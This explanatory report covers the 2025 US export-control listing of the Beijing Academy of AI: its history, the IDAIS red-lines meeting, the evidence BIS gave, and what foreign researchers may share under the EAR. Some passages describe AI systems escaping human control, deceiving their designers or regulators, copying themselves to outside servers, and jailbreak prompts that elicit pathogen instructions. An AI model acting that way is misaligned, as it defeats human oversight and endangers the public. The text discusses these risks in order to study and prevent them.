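# The US Export-Control Listing of the Beijing Academy of AI and Its Effect on Safety Cooperation

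## What is the Beijing Academy of AI, and why did safety researchers meet there?

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), also called Zhiyuan, is a non-profit research institute in Beijing's university district. It builds large AI models, publishes many of them for anyone to download, and runs one of China's main AI conferences. In the years up to early 2025, it also regularly hosted Chinese and Western scientists who wanted to discuss the most serious risks of AI, including the risk that people lose control of it. On 25 March 2025, the US Commerce Department put the academy on its Entity List, a list of foreign organizations that nobody may send certain goods, software or technology to without a US license.

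### Founding, money and control

China's national AI plan of 2017 set broad goals and left ministries and cities to work out how to meet them. The city of Beijing responded in November 2018 with the Zhiyuan Action Plan, which the academy would carry out. According to DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* (2020), the Ministry of Science and Technology and the Beijing city government announced the plan and established the academy together. The science minister, Wang Zhigang, and the mayor, Chen Jining, attended the founding on 14 November, according to a Peking University notice, *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean of Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence* (Deng, 2018).

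The city government seems to have played a larger part in the academy than the national science ministry. Deng writes that the academy is directed by the city government and the government of Haidian, the district where Peking University and Tsinghua University have their campuses. The Beijing Municipal Government says that its science commission and Haidian District launched the academy. A conference report in *ChinAI #73* (2019), a newsletter on Chinese AI, gives the same account and adds that the science ministry had a supporting role. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024), a survey of Chinese institutions that do safety work, lists both the city and the ministry as funders.

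The Beijing Academy of AI's founding backers included Peking University, Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and companies such as Baidu, ByteDance and Xiaomi. Huang Tiejun headed Peking University's computer science department when he became the Beijing academy's first dean, and Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor, led its center for open data. An early program offered stipends, data and research money to leading Chinese AI scientists and aimed to reach 300 of them over three years. DigiChina counted 65 scholars in the program by January 2020, only four of whom worked in the private sector.

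Whether all this makes the academy an arm of the state depends on whether one means its management or its funding. BAAI calls itself a non-profit institute that brings universities and industry together. Deng's notice calls it a "new research and development institution", which appears to refer to an official Chinese category. In an introduction to CSET's *Guiding Opinions on Promoting the Development of New-Style Research and Development Institutions*, a translation of the government policy on such bodies, the translators explain that the state does not run them and that they have income besides government money. This describes the general policy, not the academy's charter. Elmgren and Guest group BAAI with two other institutes that the Chinese state funds wholly or mostly, which is compatible with the academy managing itself.

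Outsiders have a harder time judging how much officials steer the research itself. Huang said scholars in the stipend program could pursue any AI project they liked, except those on a "negative list" that the academy did not publish.

### What the academy makes

The academy's best-known early product was Wu Dao, a series of large models. The second version, released in June 2021, had 1.75 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers learned in training), ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. Parameter counts are a poor guide to quality, and Wu Dao 2.0 used only some of its parameters at a time, but the release made the academy known abroad. Later models found more everyday use. The BGE models, for example, convert passages of text into lists of numbers so that search programs can match them by meaning, and developers in many countries have built them into their software. The academy has also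 released datasets, including WuDaoCorpora, a large collection of Chinese text for training language models.

The city government credited the academy with assisting in more than 1,470 papers in its first three years, along with 78 applications for Chinese patents. This is a large output for an institute with about a hundred employees in 2023, and much of it depends on the wider circle of scholars the academy supports. Its research program has included hardware from the start, when one of its four announced research areas was the structure of intelligent systems and the chips that run them.

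The academy tests models mainly with FlagEval, an open-source platform. Most of its tests measure ability, such as how well a model reasons, but it also has a "safety and values" category, which Elmgren and Guest examined. Some tests in that category would be familiar to a Western safety institute. They check whether a model helps with cyberattacks or other crimes, or gives away private information. Others check for content that harms the national image or slanders the Communist Party. At the time of their survey, FlagEval had no test of whether a model could escape human control, for instance by copying itself to a server that its developer does not run.

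The academy's leaders talked about loss of control over AI, but its testing platform did not measure it. Elmgren and Guest found some relevant technical work by people at the academy, but in *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, the summary of their survey, they judged that its most significant contribution to safety was probably promoting international cooperation.

### How it became a host for safety exchange

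In May 2019, six months after the academy's founding, its center for AI ethics and safety released the Beijing AI Principles. Peking University, Tsinghua University and an industry body whose members included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent helped write them. Most of the text covers familiar issues such as privacy and fairness, but it also calls for continuous research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, and of superintelligence, which would surpass them.

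Huang went further in 2021 as a co-author of *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, although he did not give his BAAI affiliation on the paper. Elmgren and Guest rank it among the most detailed academic papers in Mandarin on how very capable systems might escape human control. Its arguments are familiar from the English-language literature. Goals are hard to specify well enough, so a system told to make people smile might stimulate their facial muscles instead of making them happy. A capable system might also behave as its makers wish only until they can no longer switch it off. Huang and his co-authors proposed several remedies, from making systems easier to interpret to closer international cooperation on AGI. They tied the danger to machines becoming conscious, which Western researchers such as Yoshua Bengio do not think is necessary.

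Zhang Hongjiang, the academy's founding chairman and a former chief executive of the software company Kingsoft, said publicly in March 2024 that at least 10 or 15 percent of spending on AI research and development should go to safety and security, because AI could lead to human extinction. *AI Safety in China #13* (2024), an issue of a newsletter from the Beijing organization Concordia AI, described this as apparently his first public call for a minimum level of safety spending. He also wanted every future model to pass a safety certification, but he still supported releasing models openly.

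Researchers could present such views at the academy's annual June conference, which drew 1,500 people in 2019, its first year. In 2023 and 2024 the program included a forum on AI safety, with foreign speakers such as Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about uncontrolled AI. The discussions also had some effect inside China. According to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), the first sign that China might set up a national safety institute came during a panel at the 2024 conference, where several Chinese speakers warmed to the idea after remarks by the American physicist Max Tegmark.

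The academy's most prominent safety event was the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists. The academy held it with the Safe AI Forum, then a project of the research organization FAR.AI, on 10 and 11 March 2024 at the Aman Summer Palace, a hotel in Beijing. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) lists among the participants Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Zhang and Huang took part for the academy, and the governance scholars Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto also attended. On the first day the group compared research plans and possible regulations, and agreed on "red lines", things that no AI system should do. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines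 in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five. No system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, unduly increase its own power, or substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction. Nor should any system carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines. To enforce these limits, the signatories wanted governments to register the largest training runs and developers to prove that their systems would comply. They also asked both to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. On the second day the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials and to company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.AI. FAR.AI reported that the officials were enthusiastic, but did not name them.

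IDAIS's page *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks from AI* lists 24 signatories, including three from the academy: Zhang Hongjiang, Huang (by then its chairman) and Wang Zhongyuan, its director. Concordia AI found it notable that Zhang Peng of the model developer Zhipu AI and Li Hang of ByteDance had signed, since neither had expressed major concern about such risks before. It also pointed out that the statement was not binding, so the two companies had made no concrete commitments. Even Zhang Hongjiang gave a figure of only 10 or 15 percent later that month, less than half the share in the statement he had just signed.

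Two days after the meeting ended, Premier Li Qiang visited the academy. *AI Safety in China #12* recorded that he also visited Baidu that day, and that his subject was the importance of AI to future economic growth. Although he hadn't come to discuss red lines, his visit shows that the academy had the government's attention. This made it a useful host for the Safe AI Forum, a Western group that wanted its warnings to reach people with power over Chinese AI. The academy also built large models itself, and its leaders already took the danger seriously. A purely academic host could have had leaders with the same concerns, but probably not the experience of building large models or the government's attention.

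The same closeness to the state could make a foreign partner hesitate. In October 2024, Elmgren and Guest warned that foreign safety institutes should think carefully before working with a different institute, Peng Cheng Lab in Shenzhen, because of its close links to the Chinese military. They gave no such warning in their entry on BAAI, and recommended it as one of the most promising Chinese partners for international cooperation. In February 2025, BAAI was a member of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a new network that would represent China in talks with foreign safety institutes. The United States listed BAAI the next month.

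### Export controls and the Entity List

Export controls are government rules on what may leave a country, where it may go and who may receive it. In the United States, the State Department handles exports of most weapons. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles nearly all other controlled exports, especially goods with both civilian and military uses. Its rules are called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

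The EAR cover machines, software and technical information that the rules call "items subject to the EAR". An item falls under the rules if it is in the United States, if it is of American origin and has since gone abroad, or in certain cases if a foreign manufacturer made it with American parts or technology. Emailing a technical drawing to another country can count as an export.

Most ordinary commercial goods subject to the EAR can go to most buyers without a license. Some products need one for certain destinations, whoever the customer is. Since October 2022, for example, sellers have needed a license to ship the most advanced AI chips to China. The Entity List instead imposes license requirements based on who the recipient is. BIS started the list in 1997 to name foreign organizations that might divert goods to programs for weapons of mass destruction, and the government later widened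 the grounds to cover other activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy. Each entry specifies which items need a license, and many cover every item subject to the EAR. It also states how BIS will treat applications, often with a presumption of denial, meaning BIS will refuse unless the applicant persuades it otherwise.

A manufacturer in Ohio can normally sell a plain steel server rack to a university in Beijing without a license. If an institute across the street is on the Entity List, and its entry covers all items subject to the EAR, the manufacturer must apply to BIS for a license to sell it the same rack, and may well not get one. The requirement comes from the buyer's listing, since the rack is no more dangerous at the institute than at the university. A Singaporean dealer who had bought the rack and wanted to resell it to the institute would also need a license,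 because the rules apply to American goods even when they are abroad.

The Entity List restricts what people send to a listed organization. It does not forbid them to meet its staff, speak at its conferences or sign a statement beside its chairman. The Treasury Department's list of Specially Designated Nationals (the SDN list) is much harsher, barring Americans from almost all dealings with the people and organizations on it, including services. The Entity List would not stop a scientist from flying to Beijing for another meeting like the one in March 2024, but she would have to think about what technical information and equipment she handed over.

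## What did the United States decide in March 2025, and on what evidence?

On 25 March 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added 80 organizations to the Entity List. They included Chinese developers of hypersonic weapons, would-be suppliers to Iran's drone programs, and companies linked to a South African flying school that had trained Chinese military pilots. The press release, *Commerce Further Restricts China’s Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025), put BAAI in a group of 12 organizations that had worked on advanced AI, supercomputers or AI chips. None of the five aims that BIS gave for the additions concerned AI models, although the headline mentioned artificial intelligence. The closest aim was to restrict China's access to supercomputers and quantum technology for military use.

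### The rule and its reasons

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed the group of 12 in *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), a rule that took effect the same day. The rule gives two sentences of joint reasons for listing BAAI and a little-known company, Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology. BIS wrote that both had acquired, and tried to acquire, American goods "in support of China's military modernization", and specifically that they had developed "large artificial intelligence (AI) models and advanced computing chips for defense purposes".

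These sentences do not identify a product, a purchase or a military customer. Most ordinary American products needed no license before the listing, so buying them was not an offense in itself, and the allegation depends on the words "for defense purposes". The rule also makes the allegation against BAAI and Innovation Wisdom jointly, without specifying which of them allegedly developed the models, the chips or both.

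The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made a weaker claim in its press release than in the rule. In the release, BIS said the 12 organizations had developed AI, supercomputers and chips for Chinese customers "with close ties to the country's military-industrial complex". An institute could fit that description without building anything for defense, for example by supplying a chatbot to the sales department of a company that makes naval radar. BIS may have chosen looser wording because it was describing all 12 organizations in one sentence. The rule is the legal document and the better guide to what the government alleges about BAAI.

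BIS runs the Entity List, but the End-User Review Committee decides who goes on it. Commerce chairs the committee, which also includes officials from State, Defense, Energy and, in some cases, the Treasury. The committee can add an organization by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. To add one, it needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the organization has been, is, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy.

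The legal standard for a listing is fairly low. Officials need facts they can state, but far less proof than a criminal conviction requires. American courts use similar words to decide whether a police officer had grounds to stop someone briefly in the street. A significant risk of future involvement in the work at issue is enough, but BIS wrote that BAAI had already done that work.

The rule does not include the facts on which the committee relied. The committee may have seen classified intelligence reports, but the rule mentions none. BAAI also had no formal chance to answer the allegation beforehand. American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and invite public comment before adopting it, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the Entity List, exempts these decisions from that procedure.

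This secrecy is normal for the Entity List and does not suggest that the case against BAAI was unusually weak. But it prevents outsiders from checking the government's reasoning, so they can only look for signs of military work in public sources.

### Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology

The rule lists two addresses for BAAI, one on Chengfu Road and the other at unit B201D-1 on the third floor of Building 8, 1 Zhongguancun East Road. Innovation Wisdom's only address is unit B201C-1 on the same floor. The rule also lists four other names for BAAI, including Zhiyuan and Zhiyuan Research Institute, so that exporters can recognize the academy under its Chinese name. It lists one other name for Innovation Wisdom, Wisdom Technology.

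The near-identical addresses and the shared paragraph of reasons suggest that Innovation Wisdom is connected to BAAI. It could be a company that BAAI set up to sell its technology or to buy equipment. The rule does not call it a subsidiary of the academy, though it uses that word for six companies that belong to the Chinese computer maker Inspur. BIS gives the company's name only in English, and web searches for that name and a likely Chinese equivalent found no record of who owns it or what it makes.

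This gap matters for the allegation about chips. If Innovation Wisdom designs processors and BAAI controls it, the government's claim about BAAI could be true even if no one at BAAI has ever worked on a military chip. If the two merely rent neighboring offices, evidence against the company would do little to support the claim about BAAI.

### What the listing restricts

Anyone who wants to send BAAI an item subject to the EAR now needs a license, however ordinary the item is. Exceptions normally let exporters ship some controlled goods without a license, but most of them do not apply when the recipient is on the Entity List. BIS let goods already on their way to a port on 25 March go ahead without a license if they left before the end of 24 April.

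BIS will review applications to supply BAAI and Innovation Wisdom under a presumption of denial. It set a stricter "policy of denial" for the other ten companies in the rule, under which applicants should expect a refusal whatever case they make. Six of the ten are the Inspur subsidiaries, which BIS accused of helping their parent build supercomputers for military use. The other four had provided manufacturing for Sugon, a server maker that the United States listed in 2019, and had worked on China's exascale supercomputers, which can perform at least a billion billion calculations per second.

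BIS did not explain the difference. It may have thought that some exports to a research institute would be harmless, such as equipment for a project with no military use.

All 12 organizations also received a "footnote 4 designation", named after a note at the end of the Entity List. The designation extends the license requirement to certain goods made outside the United States, even if they contain no American parts. BIS created it in October 2022 and first applied it to 28 Chinese organizations involved in supercomputing.

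Whether the designation covers an item depends on how the item was made and where it is going. The manufacturer must have made it directly from certain kinds of American software or technical information, mostly for electronics, computers and telecommunications, or in a factory whose essential equipment came from such American technology. Even then, the designation covers the item only if either the listed organization is a party to the sale, for example as the buyer or final user, or the seller knows that the item will go into something the organization makes, buys or orders.

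Suppose a company in Taiwan designs a simple network chip and has a local factory make it. The chip contains nothing from the United States, but the factory uses American machines to etch the silicon, as nearly all chip factories do. The company could normally sell the chip to a university in Beijing without an American license, but it would need one to sell the chip to BAAI.

The most powerful AI chips, including those made abroad, already needed a license for any buyer in China. Footnote 4 therefore mattered most to BAAI for ordinary electronics below that level, including weaker processors designed to stay within the limits for China. The footnote made it much harder for the academy to replace an American supplier with a Taiwanese or Korean one.

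### The comparison with Zhipu

Two months earlier, in the last days of the Biden administration, the United States had listed Zhipu AI, another Beijing AI developer. Zhipu makes the ChatGLM models, and its chief executive had signed the statement on red lines. In the rule, published on 16 January, BIS wrote that Zhipu and nine affiliated companies advanced China's military modernization "through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research" (Federal Register, 2025).

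| Organizations | Listed | Main reason | License applications | Footnote 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu AI and nine affiliates | January 2025 | AI research that advances military modernization | Presumption of denial | No |
| BAAI and Innovation Wisdom | March 2025 | AI models and chips for defense purposes | Presumption of denial | Yes |
| Six Inspur subsidiaries | March 2025 | Help with supercomputers for military use | Policy of denial | Yes |
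| Four companies linked to Sugon | March 2025 | Exascale supercomputers and manufacturing for Sugon | Policy of denial | Yes |

The reason BIS gave for listing Zhipu could apply to almost any leading Chinese AI company. Good civilian research can also help an army, so a company could fit that reason without having worked for the military or even known that the military was interested. The reason for listing BAAI is narrower, because an institute that develops something "for defense purposes" must have intended a military use, or at least had a customer who did.

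BAAI's terms were also harsher than Zhipu's, probably because of the allegation about chips. BIS accused Zhipu only of AI research, while every organization in the March rule had some alleged connection to computing hardware. Footnote 4 is meant for buyers whose access to hardware worries the government.

Zhipu's headquarters, in Building 9 at 1 Zhongguancun East Road, are also next to the building where BAAI and Innovation Wisdom have their units. The site is a science park beside Tsinghua University with many technology companies, so being neighbors there is weak evidence that two organizations are connected.

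### How the academy and the Chinese government replied

BAAI responded the day after the listing. ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list* quotes its statement that it was "shocked" that a "private non-profit scientific research institution" had been listed. BAAI called the listing a "wrong decision without any factual basis" and asked the United States to withdraw it. It also told Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that it shared all its research results openly with the world and took an active part in international dialogues on AI safety (*Ministries criticize US blacklisting of Chinese entities*, 2025).

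BAAI cited its record to support the claim of openness. *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* (Cheng, 2025), in the state newspaper China Daily, reported that BAAI had released about 200 models and nearly 100 datasets, with model downloads "exceeding 600 million". *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI* (Chen), in the South China Morning Post, gave the download figure as "nearly 600 million". Either number is large for an academic institute, but download counts include repeated and automated downloads, so they overstate the number of users.

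The academy calls itself "non-governmental" in Chen's article and "private" in ABC News's, probably two translations of the same Chinese phrase. Both words may accurately describe its legal form, but they leave out its state backing. That backing does not make the academy a military body, since many civilian universities have it too.

BAAI's claim of openness addresses part of the allegation, since an institute that publishes everything has no secret military models. But an institute can release 200 models and still do unpublished work for a particular customer. In the passages the press quoted, BAAI rejected the decision as a whole but did not say whether it had ever worked for a military customer, what chips it had developed or how it was connected to Innovation Wisdom. Specific denials would have been more informative, although it is hard to rebut an accusation that contains no details.

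China's foreign and commerce ministries responded to the whole group of listings and offered no evidence about the academy. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused the United States of abusing export controls, called the move "typical hegemonism" and asked Washington to "stop overstretching the concept of national security". The commerce ministry said the listings did not help the two governments resolve their differences through dialogue. Both ministries promised necessary measures to protect Chinese companies but did not specify any in the remarks that Global Times reported.

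### Public evidence of military work

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) is the best public source on who supplies AI to China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). It draws on 2,857 notices of AI-related PLA contract awards from January 2023 to December 2024. Keywords and a language model were used to pick out the relevant notices, and people checked the cases where the two methods disagreed. The study's definition of AI-related work included AI models and specialized AI chips, which BIS accused BAAI and Innovation Wisdom of developing.

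The notices name 1,560 winners. McFaul and colleagues counted subsidiaries as part of their parent organizations and looked closely at the 338 winners that had at least two contracts. The individual organizations with the most contracts were state-owned arms makers and defense universities, but nearly three-quarters of the 338 were companies that reported no state ownership. Civilian universities also won contracts.

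BAAI does not appear in their discussion of these suppliers, which is weak evidence in its favor. An institute could have done a great deal of military work without appearing there, because they name only a small share of the contract winners and did not profile organizations with a single contract. They also had no access to classified contracts and were missing some notices from early 2023.

Some of the academy's founding backers did win contracts. Tsinghua University won seven, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes won 92. Its Institute of Automation won one to develop algorithms that detect magnetic anomalies. These algorithms probably have a use in military sensors.

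These contracts should not be counted as BAAI's, because Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences are huge organizations and most of their researchers have nothing to do with BAAI. But BAAI has supported many scholars who hold posts elsewhere, and one of them could have worked on a defense contract at a university while receiving BAAI money. American officials might regard that as military work by BAAI, while BAAI would probably regard it as the university's business. It is unclear from the rule whether the government had such cases in mind.

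Public evidence can sometimes support an allegation like the one against BAAI. In December 2022, the United States listed the Nanjing Research Institute of Electronic Engineering, part of a state-owned defense electronics group, and cited its work on AI chips for military modernization. The institute advertises products that help with military decisions on its website. In the contract notices, McFaul and colleagues found five contracts awarded to it, including one worth $5.1 million for a system to combine large amounts of data. This evidence leaves little doubt that the institute works for the military, though it doesn't prove the specific claim about chips.

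There is no comparable public record for BAAI. General web searches in English and Chinese turn up no documented military work by the academy. Elmgren and Guest did not warn of military links at BAAI in their survey five months before the listing. The allegation about chips is plausible because the academy's early research program included them, but chip research is not inherently military.

A more thorough check would trace the academy's joint papers with defense universities, the partners in its chip projects and the other jobs of its staff. A clean reputation is also weak evidence by itself. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that rates Chinese universities by their military links, had rated East China Normal University as low risk, yet the university won five of the contracts in the study, including one for software to help unmanned vehicles navigate.

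McFaul and colleagues also found that the United States had not sanctioned the vast majority of the research institutions and companies without declared state ownership in their data. Many organizations with published military contracts were therefore free to buy ordinary American goods, while BAAI, with no known contract, was not. The government may have had better information about BAAI than about the others. It may also have cared more about an institute that could build large models than about a small company selling drone parts.

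Taiwan has also put BAAI on its export-control list, according to OpenSanctions' *Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a database of official blacklists. This matters in practice because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. But it adds little evidence against the academy. The Taiwanese entry has the same addresses as the American one, down to the unit number, so Taiwan's officials probably copied it and may not have investigated the academy themselves.

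### Open models that a military can download

Much of what BAAI makes is available to anyone, including the PLA. A military laboratory can download one of its published models without the academy knowing.

The PLA already uses other developers' models in this way. In June 2024, researchers from two civilian universities and the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's main research institution, described ChatBIT, a system for analyzing intelligence from public sources. They had built it on Llama, a model the American company Meta released for download. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, reported that ChatBIT appeared to outperform comparable models in demonstrations.

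*Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, gives more examples from Chinese patent applications. The PLA's National University of Defense Technology proposed using versions of Llama to process satellite images. A research institute of Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, designed a military model based on ChatGLM, which Zhipu had developed with Tsinghua. The military model was meant to help at every stage of intelligence work, from planning what to collect to judging whether the results were accurate. Haver warns that organizations selling such tools have reason to exaggerate how well they work, and a patent application does not show that soldiers use the invention.

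The domestic developers Haver names in her main findings are DeepSeek, Tsinghua, Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud. BAAI is not among them, though she does not present the list as complete. The PLA could plausibly have used the academy's work too. Its BGE search models, for example, would suit an intelligence office that has to search millions of pages.

Such use would not show that BAAI had developed the models for defense, just as ChatBIT does not show that Meta built Llama for the Chinese army. To support the reason in the rule, the government would need evidence of the academy's own conduct, such as a contract, a model adapted to a military customer's needs or help with installing one. A military download of a BAAI model would fit the broader reason that BIS gave for listing Zhipu, that its research advanced military modernization. That reason applies whether or not the developer intended the military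 use. The listing does not stop the PLA from copying models that BAAI has already published.

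## What may a foreign researcher still lawfully do with the academy?

Scientists from outside China may still speak at BAAI's conferences, write papers with its staff and download its models without an American license. They generally need one to give the academy equipment, or code and technical information that they don't plan to publish. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016), last updated in November 2025, confirm that American companies may deal with listed organizations, but add that any such transaction carries a "red flag", a warning sign that calls for extra checks.

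### What counts as an export

The academy's entry requires a license for exports, reexports and in-country transfers. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines all three terms. An export is any shipment or transmission out of the United States. A reexport sends an item from one foreign country to another, as would happen if a laboratory in Toronto forwarded American software to Beijing. An in-country transfer gives an item a new user or a new use within one foreign country, so Peking University would need a license to lend BAAI an American server.

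People can also export technical information by talking. A "release" occurs when a foreigner learns controlled technology or sees source code, whether by inspecting equipment, reading a document or speaking with a colleague. A release inside the United States is a "deemed export" to the country where the person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. Most ordinary technical information can go to China without a license, so an American laboratory can usually share it with a visitor from an unlisted Chinese university. The laboratory may need a license to share the same information with a visitor from BAAI, because BIS also applies a listed organization's license requirements to its employees.

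Under the EAR, "technology" means only information that someone needs to develop, make, use or maintain a product, and other information falls outside the regulations. A lecture on why advanced AI might resist being switched off probably contains no technology in this sense, while instructions for building a training cluster would contain a lot.

BAAI's license requirement does not automatically extend to companies BAAI owns, unless they are listed themselves or act as a front for it. In September 2025, BIS issued a rule extending such requirements to any company at least half owned by listed organizations, then suspended it that November. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. If the rule comes back into force, a researcher working with a BAAI spin-off will need to know who owns it.

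### Published information and fundamental research

Most academic work with the academy is lawful because the EAR exclude published information and the results of fundamental research. An item outside the EAR needs no license, whoever receives it.

Under section 734.7, technology and software count as published once anyone may obtain them and pass them on. A researcher can publish by putting a file on a public website, placing a document in an open library or handing out material at a conference that the interested public can attend. The exclusion also covers an unpublished manuscript, dataset or algorithm sent to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers, organizers of open conferences or people doing fundamental research, provided that the author intends it to become public if accepted. Some encryption software remains subject to the EAR even after publication, but few AI safety projects would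 involve it.

Section 734.8 excludes technology and software that arise from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. BIS defines fundamental research as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, and on which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. A sponsor may still read a draft to check that it doesn't reveal the sponsor's secrets, and a university may briefly delay publication to protect a patent.

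The exclusion covers the results of research but not everything used to produce them. Suppose a company lends a university its private software for a study of how language models deceive people. The findings are outside the EAR if the authors are free to publish them. The software is still subject to the EAR, and the university would need a license to send it to a BAAI co-author. In the November 2025 version of its answer on joint research with listed universities, BIS warns that input data may be subject to the EAR. An earlier version did not mention input data.

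This distinction is awkward for safety research, because responsible researchers sometimes withhold results. A team that finds a reliable way to make a chatbot explain how to grow a pathogen may publish the finding but keep the working prompts secret. Once researchers decide to restrict a result, it becomes subject to the EAR if it is technology or software that the rules cover. BIS also says that research is not fundamental if the researchers restrict publication of its outcome or methods. The team could therefore publish the prompts to everyone, including BAAI, but might need a license to send them privately to one colleague there. The definition of fundamental research mentions only proprietary and national security restrictions, so a lawyer could argue that withholding for public safety is different, but the rules do not settle the question.

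### Case 1: giving a public talk in Beijing

A researcher may give a public talk at the BAAI Conference without a license. Section 734.7 covers material distributed without limits at an open conference, and it lets her send the slides to the organizers beforehand. The EAR do not stop her from accepting a fee or a hotel room, since BIS says the regulations do not in themselves prohibit bank transfers involving listed organizations.

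A researcher needs to be more careful in private. If a BAAI engineer asks her over dinner how her company speeds up its training runs, an answer with unpublished technical details could be a release that needs a license. A closed meeting such as the one in March 2024 doesn't count as an open conference, but participants can still discuss published work, policy and general ideas about risk.

A researcher visiting the academy can normally take her own laptop. Ordinary laptops need no export license for China, and BAAI is not a party to the export if she keeps the laptop under her control and takes it home. Leaving it as a gift would be an export to the academy. She should also remove confidential files that her hosts might see.

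### Case 2: writing a paper meant for publication

Joint papers are lawful without a license if everyone involved is free to publish the results. BIS confirms this for companies working with listed universities, and nothing in section 734.8 suggests that research institutes are treated differently. The authors may exchange drafts, unpublished results and the underlying code while they work. The exclusion still applies if a journal rejects the paper, because it depends on their intention to publish.

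Contract terms can bring even harmless research under export controls. If a company pays for the project and can veto publication, the work is no longer fundamental research, and exchanges with the academy may need a license. The same could happen if the academy insisted on keeping some results private. Researchers can reduce the risk by agreeing in writing at the start to publish everything, and by using only public data and software.

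### Case 3: sharing unpublished code, weights or test data

Whether a researcher may share material with BAAI depends mainly on whether she intends to publish it. She may send a BAAI co-author the code for an experiment if they plan to release it with the paper. She generally needs a license to send code that her laboratory intends to keep private, even if the code is ordinary. Under section 734.19, someone who knowingly gives a BAAI employee access to a private code repository, for example by sharing a password, needs the same authorization as she would to send the code.

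Model weights, the learned numbers in a trained model, are a doubtful case. In January 2025 the Biden administration created a specific control on the weights of the most powerful closed models. BIS formally removed it in November 2026, along with most of the rule that contained it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The removal makes it easier to send weights to an ordinary foreign company, but it probably doesn't help with BAAI, whose entry covers every item subject to the EAR, including items that no specific control mentions. A laboratory's unpublished weights would still fall under the entry if they count as software or technology, and a cautious lawyer would assume that they do.

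Some test data may not count as technology. A list of trick questions for testing whether a chatbot flatters its users, for example, contains no information on how to make or operate a product. Detailed model answers about producing a pathogen might contain such information, and sending them to China could require a license even without the listing. If the data fall between these two cases, a researcher can ask BIS for an advisory opinion or publish the data.

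A foreign developer that uploaded an unreleased model's weights to FlagEval, the academy's testing platform, would be exporting them to BAAI. It could probably let BAAI's researchers query the model on a server in the United States instead. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that BIS has historically not treated such access as an export, as long as the foreign users cannot download the software and do not receive any code, license keys or controlled technology.

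### Case 4: lending cloud computing or bringing hardware

A foreign researcher needs a license to bring hardware subject to the EAR for the academy to keep or use, even as a donation, and BIS will presumably refuse. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) describes BIS guidance from May 2026 on a separate restriction, under which sellers need a license to supply advanced AI chips to an organization headquartered in China, even at an office elsewhere. Sellers would therefore still need a license to supply these chips to a BAAI laboratory in Singapore.

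The listing also affects products that BAAI already owns. Some software stops working unless the supplier sends a new digital key when the subscription runs out. The rules treat the key like the software itself, so a supplier now needs a license to renew a subscription that BAAI bought before March 2025.

Lending computing time over the internet is easier, though BIS leaves real doubt. BIS (2009) advised that providing cloud computing capacity is not subject to the EAR, and BIS (2014) returned to that opinion in a letter about software that customers use online without downloading. On that view, a university could let a BAAI co-author run an experiment on its machines, as long as it did not also give him restricted code.

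BIS has since narrowed this freedom. Its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) warned that giving Chinese parties access to advanced chips for training AI models could require a license. *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, another Wiley Rein alert, explains that the requirement applies when someone has "knowledge" that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS has accused BAAI of developing models "for defense purposes", a broader category than military intelligence. The accusation alone probably does not give a lender the required knowledge, but it does make it harder for the lender to claim ignorance.

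According to Morrison Foerster, the interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 also requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center if the supplier knows the center will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to organizations headquartered in China and certain other countries. The unit combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. The threshold equals roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far more than most academic experiments need. It appears to apply to all such customers of a data center combined, so a small loan of computing power to BAAI could push a center that already serves large Chinese companies over the threshold.

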